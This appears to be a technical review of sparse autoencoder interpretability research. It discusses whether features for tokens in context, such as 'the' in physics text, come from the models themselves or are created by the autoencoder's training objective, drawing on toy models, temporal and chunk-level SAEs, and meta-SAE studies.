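| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
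|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The increase in complexity is large, but they call the results preliminary because the sample is small. A second test supports the finding. For the passage that most activated each feature, they measured how many of the last tokens the feature needed to reach 90 percent of its full strength. More features needed at least three tokens in the tokenized SAE than in an ordinary one. This test does not distinguish features for long n-grams from features for kinds of text, since both need several tokens.

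### Are single-token features a sign of a small dictionary or a large one?

Dooms and Wilhelm found that features become more token-specific as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues found single-token features, such as the one for " P", in small dictionaries and narrower replacements in large ones. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

Dooms and Wilhelm fed each vocabulary token to GPT-2 Small on its own and counted how many strongly activated each feature. Features in larger SAEs had lower counts. This test measures the range of *tokens* that activate a feature, whereas Bricken and colleagues looked at the range of *contexts* in which a feature fires on the same token. Both ranges can shrink as the dictionary grows, and both are narrow for a token-in-context feature.

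The lone-token test can also misclassify features because it contains no context. A feature for "the" in physics would look like a single-token feature if it responded strongly to "the" alone, and the test would miss it entirely if it activated only in physics text.

The SAEs were also trained on activations from different parts of their models. GPT-2's residual stream at layer 8 still carries much of the token's identity, so a larger dictionary there can have separate features for more of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer model, and that model can use the current token's identity for prediction without the MLP. Running both tests on the same series of dictionaries would show how much of the difference comes from the layer.

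### Measurements from 2026

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) covers 3.5 million features from five models and finds that single-token features cluster in the first layer and become much rarer with scale. In the first layer, they are about 46 times as common in GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma models, as in LlamaScope, a similar collection for Llama. GemmaScope's features fire only above a learned threshold, while LlamaScope uses the top-k rule, but that difference may not be the cause. Cho and colleagues compared eight SAE designs at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that single-token features made up 0.92 to 0.99 percent of every dictionary.

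Even in the first layer, Cho and colleagues' highest figure for single-token features was 1.35 percent, far below Dooms and Wilhelm's 35 to 45 percent. Much of this gap comes from how they define such features. Cho and colleagues require a complete word and a steep drop after the strongest activation, while Dooms and Wilhelm count any feature that mainly rebuilds common tokens, including features that several tokens share.

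Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning because they fired more on written-out reasoning than on ordinary text. They first measured how much of a feature's total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, this share was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. But this measure cannot distinguish single-token from token-in-context features, because a feature for "the" in mathematics also gets most of its activation from one token.

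They next ran a test that can separate the two, inserting each feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text and measuring whether its activation rose. In each setup, they tested the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text, and 45 to 90 percent responded, counting rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 setups of their main comparison, 23 to 66 percent had a large rise, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Some insertions were two- or three-token sequences, or tokens with their usual preceding words, so the features that responded include n-gram features.

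For 248 of the features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples, which were either ordinary passages that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met their definition of a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". So a feature can depend on context and still track only a style of writing. This undermines claims that a feature detects reasoning, but not a label such as "the" in mathematical text, which describes only a token and the kind of text it appears in.

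### SAEs that favor context over tokens

Some researchers have changed SAE training to get fewer token-specific features. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a passage's subject changes slowly while its words change constantly. They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for high-level features, which are trained to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own. The other 80 percent reconstruct what those features miss.

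A further loss term encourages the high-level features to stay steady from one token to the next. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be their activations at token $t$ of passage $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ passages, one half of the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when neighboring tokens in one passage have similar high-level activations and different passages do not. A physics feature can stay active throughout a passage and satisfy this. A feature for "the" in physics switches off at the next word, so the loss works against it.

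On exam questions, the high-level features of Pythia-160m grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the low-level features grouped them more by part of speech. Bhalla and colleagues report that the SAEs remained competitive at reconstruction. But the new term does not apply to the low-level features, which make up most of the dictionary, so token-in-context features can still form there.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged a model's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and gave each chunk, rather than each token, one set of feature activations. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs that average. Their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of the neighboring chunk, which the model processes separately, so encoding the subject the chunks share helps it more than encoding exact wording. They compared both with token-level SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using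 the same training text and 65,536 features each.

In a sample of 1,000 features, 34.8 percent of those from Mean-Chunk responded to a stable concept that no simple surface rule explained, compared with 17.2 percent for a standard token-level SAE. Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for a Temporal SAE.

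The largest difference was in detecting backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk still detected 66 percent of cases, while the Temporal and standard SAEs detected under 5 percent. The Temporal SAE's steadier features therefore helped it follow subjects much more than they helped it follow this kind of reasoning. However, it had the best results on the original reasoning passages, which contained the cue words.

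Chunk-level SAEs lose the detail that defines a token-in-context feature. An average over 32 or more tokens can show that a passage is about physics and contains "the", but not what the model represented at a particular "the". To study why the model favors "Lagrangian" after one "the" and "dataset" after another, researchers need features computed at each token.

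## Does the model represent the pair, or does the autoencoder create it?

Bricken and colleagues borrowed a distinction between local and compositional codes to interpret their many features for "the". A local code has a separate unit for each combination, such as "the" in physics. A compositional code has one unit for "the" and another for physics, and both are active when "the" appears in physics text.

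### Colored shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains local and compositional codes with an example from a 1989 paper on neural coding. To represent objects that come in five colors and three shapes, a local code needs 15 neurons, one for each colored shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each color and one for each shape, and each object activates two of them.

A local code needs more units than a compositional code, but it lets the next layer select any set of objects. For example, a later neuron could respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. No weighted sum over a compositional code can do this. The two wanted objects together use the units for black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do the two unwanted ones, so both pairs have the same total. If the sums for both wanted objects exceed a threshold,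 the sum for at least one unwanted object must exceed it too.

The codes are hard to tell apart with a linear probe. A probe can detect red in a local code by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and red triangles, even though no neuron represents red alone. Similarly, a probe that detects physics text at the word "the" does not show that the model has a separate physics feature.

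The large number of features in a local code for "the" is also a weak reason to doubt that the model has them. Olah points out that $m$ neurons can represent only about $m$ features that combine freely, but exponentially many in superposition if the features do not combine. Features for "the" in different subjects rarely need to be active together, so a model could pack many of them into a few neurons.

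Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that the model's code is compositional and the autoencoder makes it look local, in which case a better training method might recover separate features for "the" and physics from the same model. The second is that the model's own code is at least partly local, which they thought was likely to be true to some extent.

### Why an autoencoder might create the pair

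Suppose the model represents "the" and physics as perpendicular unit vectors $t$ and $p$, so its activation on "the" in a physics text is $t + p$. An SAE with separate features for each reconstructs this with two activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along $(t+p)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it equally well with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29 percent. Training a top-k SAE also favors the combined feature, because it uses one of the $k$ allowed activations instead of two.

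The match is exact only if "the" and physics always occur in the same proportion. If physics were half as strong, the combined feature alone would leave an error. If its encoder could produce the right activations, the SAE could correct this error by also activating a "the" feature at 0.5, for a total activation of about 1.21 instead of 1.5 with separate features.

Covering every pairing of ten tokens and ten contexts takes 100 combined features but only 20 separate ones. An autoencoder with a limited dictionary should therefore combine the most common pairs first and add rarer ones as the dictionary grows. This fits the many features found for "the", "of" and periods, but a model that learned pairs itself would probably also start with common ones, since they affect the most predictions.

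A feature's firing pattern can't show whether the model represents the pair, because the SAE's encoder can also compute the conjunction. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because they worried that stronger methods might recover features that the model could not access. But their model has no second MLP to read the first one's activations, so even an SAE's encoder can detect combinations that nothing later in the model could.

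Similar features also appear in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues matched each feature in A/1 with the closest feature from transformer B, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it unlikely that the features are accidents of a single run. However, both SAEs had the same penalty and learned from the same kind of text, so they could have created the same pairs. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that dictionary learning might consistently produce such features.

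### Toy models with known features

Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty could lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of a model's true features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this on networks whose true features they knew. Each input had one of two features from one set and one of two from another, like an object with one of two colors and one of two shapes. The network compressed these four possible features into two numbers, then tried to rebuild the input. Each number was a weighted sum of the input's feature values, so the network necessarily represented a pair as the sum of its two features' representations.

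The network placed the two colors at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the two coordinates mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red circle", rather than the true features, which are the individual colors and shapes. When the color and shape always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found any true features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs still learned combinations almost every time. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found true features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with combinations, so the training objective itself favored combinations.

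Till had also proposed penalizing features that point in similar directions. This did not help here, because the diagonals are as far apart as the axes. With one version of the penalty, some features collapsed onto the same direction.

These results depend on what counts as a true feature. In both experiments, the SAE never saw a color without a shape. Anders and colleagues conceded that combinations might be the more natural description when the strengths were equal. In a later comment, Anders agreed that an SAE may not be able to learn which axes the researchers had in mind, though he thought that might be a problem in itself. The team also ran a version in which 75 percent of the inputs had only a color or only a shape. More SAEs found the true features, but no learning rate or penalty made this reliable.

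With two colors and two shapes, there are as many combinations as individual features, so learning the combinations takes no extra dictionary space. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the true individual features instead as the number of options grew. A language model has thousands of tokens, which should make an SAE much less likely to learn combinations. But "the" always appears in some kind of text, so an SAE is never trained on it alone. The toy models prove that an SAE can create pairs that the network does not represent, but they cannot show how often this happens in a language model.

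### Why a model might need the pair

Bricken and colleagues base their case for a local code on the model's predictions. Separate features for "the" and physics can only add their effects on the logits, with one raising words that follow "the" and the other raising words common in physics. The model may need "sharper" predictions than this sum allows.

For example, suppose a word's score should rise by 4 after "the" in physics text and stay at 0 otherwise. The best additive rule, by least squares with the four cases weighted equally, starts at −1 and adds 2 for "the" and 2 for physics:

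| Current token | Text | Score needed | Best additive score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | physics | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| "the" | other | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| other | physics | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| other | other | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Other weightings change the individual errors but cannot remove them all. Under any additive rule, the scores in the first and last rows have the same total as those in the middle two, as with the colored shapes. The needed totals are 4 for the first and last rows and 0 for the middle two, so the sizes of the four errors add up to at least 4. A feature that fires only on "the" in physics avoids these errors.

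But a model may not often need a score like this. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so adding them multiplies the odds. If "the" and physics each add 2 to the logit of "Lagrangian", each multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 7.4, and together they multiply them by about 55. So separate features can strongly favor "Lagrangian" after "the" in physics. The argument for a local code holds only if there are words whose correct logit differs from the sum of the separate features' contributions.

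Text statistics could show how common such words are. Let $L$ be the log odds of one next word against a reference word in each of the four cases. Addition is sufficient if

$$L_{\text{the, physics}} - L_{\text{the, other}} - L_{\text{other, physics}} + L_{\text{other, other}} = 0 .$$

The further this quantity is from zero, the more the model gains by representing the pair.

The MLP in Bricken and colleagues' model also isn't needed much for simple additive effects, because the embedding and attention can supply them directly to the logits. The MLP can therefore be used for combinations of token and context.

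In a deeper model, the middle layers can keep "the" and physics separate without making the predictions less sharp, because later layers can combine them before the output. The argument from predictions is therefore strongest for the last MLP, which is the only one in Bricken and colleagues' model.

### A German neuron and later trigrams

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found this kind of later combination in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One neuron in layer 3 activates on German text, distinguishing it from English with an F1 score of 0.97. Neurons in later layers detect common German sequences and predict how they continue, but only if the German neuron has been active.

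To measure this dependence, Quirke and colleagues fixed the German neuron at the average value it takes on English text. The model's loss rose by more than 10 percent on German text and more than doubled on a set of 189 German trigrams (three-token sequences). They then separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German words, but most of the increase in trigram loss came through later layers. In a further check, they placed the trigrams after 20 random common German tokens, so the effect did not depend on a particular preceding sentence.

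Quirke and colleagues selected these trigrams because holding the neuron's activation fixed made the model much worse at predicting them, mainly through its effect on later layers. The researchers make no claim about German n-grams in general. The results establish that the model combines a context with specific tokens, but not how often it does so.

The checkpoints also suggest that the model doesn't combine the token with its context to make better predictions. The model learned almost all the trigrams around checkpoint 10, but its trigram predictions hardly depended on the German neuron until about checkpoint 30. That dependence grew for the rest of training, but the predictions did not improve. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the dependence reduces interference, because requiring German text stops unrelated passages from partly activating the trigram neurons. If so, combining a token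 with its context may help a model even where separate features would predict equally well.

The same model therefore has a separate German signal in layer 3 and combinations of German with particular tokens in later layers. An SAE could create a feature for a token in German at one layer, while a similar feature at another layer could reflect a combination that the model itself represents.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured more broadly how much later layers make features interact. In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE features at one position and recorded how each removal affected tasks such as subject-verb agreement and factual recall. They then tried to predict these effects by adding up each feature's individual effect, with or without a term for each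 pair of features.

Individual effects explained most of the variation in many settings, including about 98 percent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Adding pairs improved the ranking of unseen combinations in all 18 settings, but the average rank correlation was already 0.978 and rose only to 0.996. Interactions mattered more when Ma, Mei and Sala steered models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, where adding pairs raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

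Later layers therefore do more than add the features' effects, although addition is often a good approximation. Because the experiment starts from the SAE's own features, it can't show whether the model keeps "the" and physics separate. If the SAE has already merged the two into one feature, the experiment can't measure an interaction between them.

### Taking SAE features apart

If an SAE built its feature for "the" in physics text from two separate directions, it should be possible to recover them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a "meta-SAE", a second autoencoder trained on the directions of the first one's features instead of on the model's activations. The first SAE was trained on GPT-2 Small and had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first SAE's directions.

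A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs with small dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the closest feature from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

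These results suggest that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of broader ones, as expected from the argument about the sparsity penalty. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the features' directions. The remaining variance could be specific to each combination, or 2,304 parts could have been too few to capture it.

Even a perfect breakdown would not prove that the autoencoder created the pair. If the model had its own unit for "the" in physics, that unit would share some effects with other "the" features and some with other physics features, so it would probably point partly toward each, and its direction would also break down into a "the" part and a physics part.

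A feature's direction also shows only what the feature adds to the activations, not when the model adds it. A neuron could fire only on "the" in physics text and still write the sum of a general "the" direction and a general physics direction. The feature's direction would then split exactly into those two directions, even though the model had computed the conjunction.

A more direct test would compare the model's own activations without using an SAE. Let $a$ be the average activation vector in each of the four cases, with another common word such as "of" in place of "other". A purely compositional code would give

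$$a_{\text{the, physics}} - a_{\text{the, other}} - a_{\text{of, physics}} + a_{\text{of, other}} = 0 .$$

The result is unlikely to be exactly zero after an MLP, because the MLP's nonlinear function mixes its inputs. The size of the result would show how much of the activation is specific to the pair.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the breakdown as a training penalty. A meta-SAE and an ordinary SAE train in alternation, and the ordinary SAE pays a penalty for each feature that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. For a feature with direction $d_i$ and reconstruction $\hat{d}_i$, the penalty is

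$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one.

On GPT-2 Large, the best version reduced the average correlation between features' firing by 7.5 percent. It also raised a score for how closely written descriptions fit the features from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6 percent of individual features improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3 percent. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 3.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for an ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made both the reconstruction and the correlations worse.

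In Levinson's examples, this penalty produced more token-in-context features, although it should discourage them if they are simply sums of a token and a context. An ordinary SAE had one feature for "too", while the SAE trained with the penalty had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers. These uses may have their own directions, which are hard to reconstruct by adding shared token and context directions.

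The penalty may also have created that separation, since it pushes an SAE's features away from shared directions even when this worsens reconstruction. Levinson looked specifically for features that had split, so the examples do not show how many pairs the penalty removed. "Cookies", like "die", changes meaning with context, so its split is weak evidence about "the".
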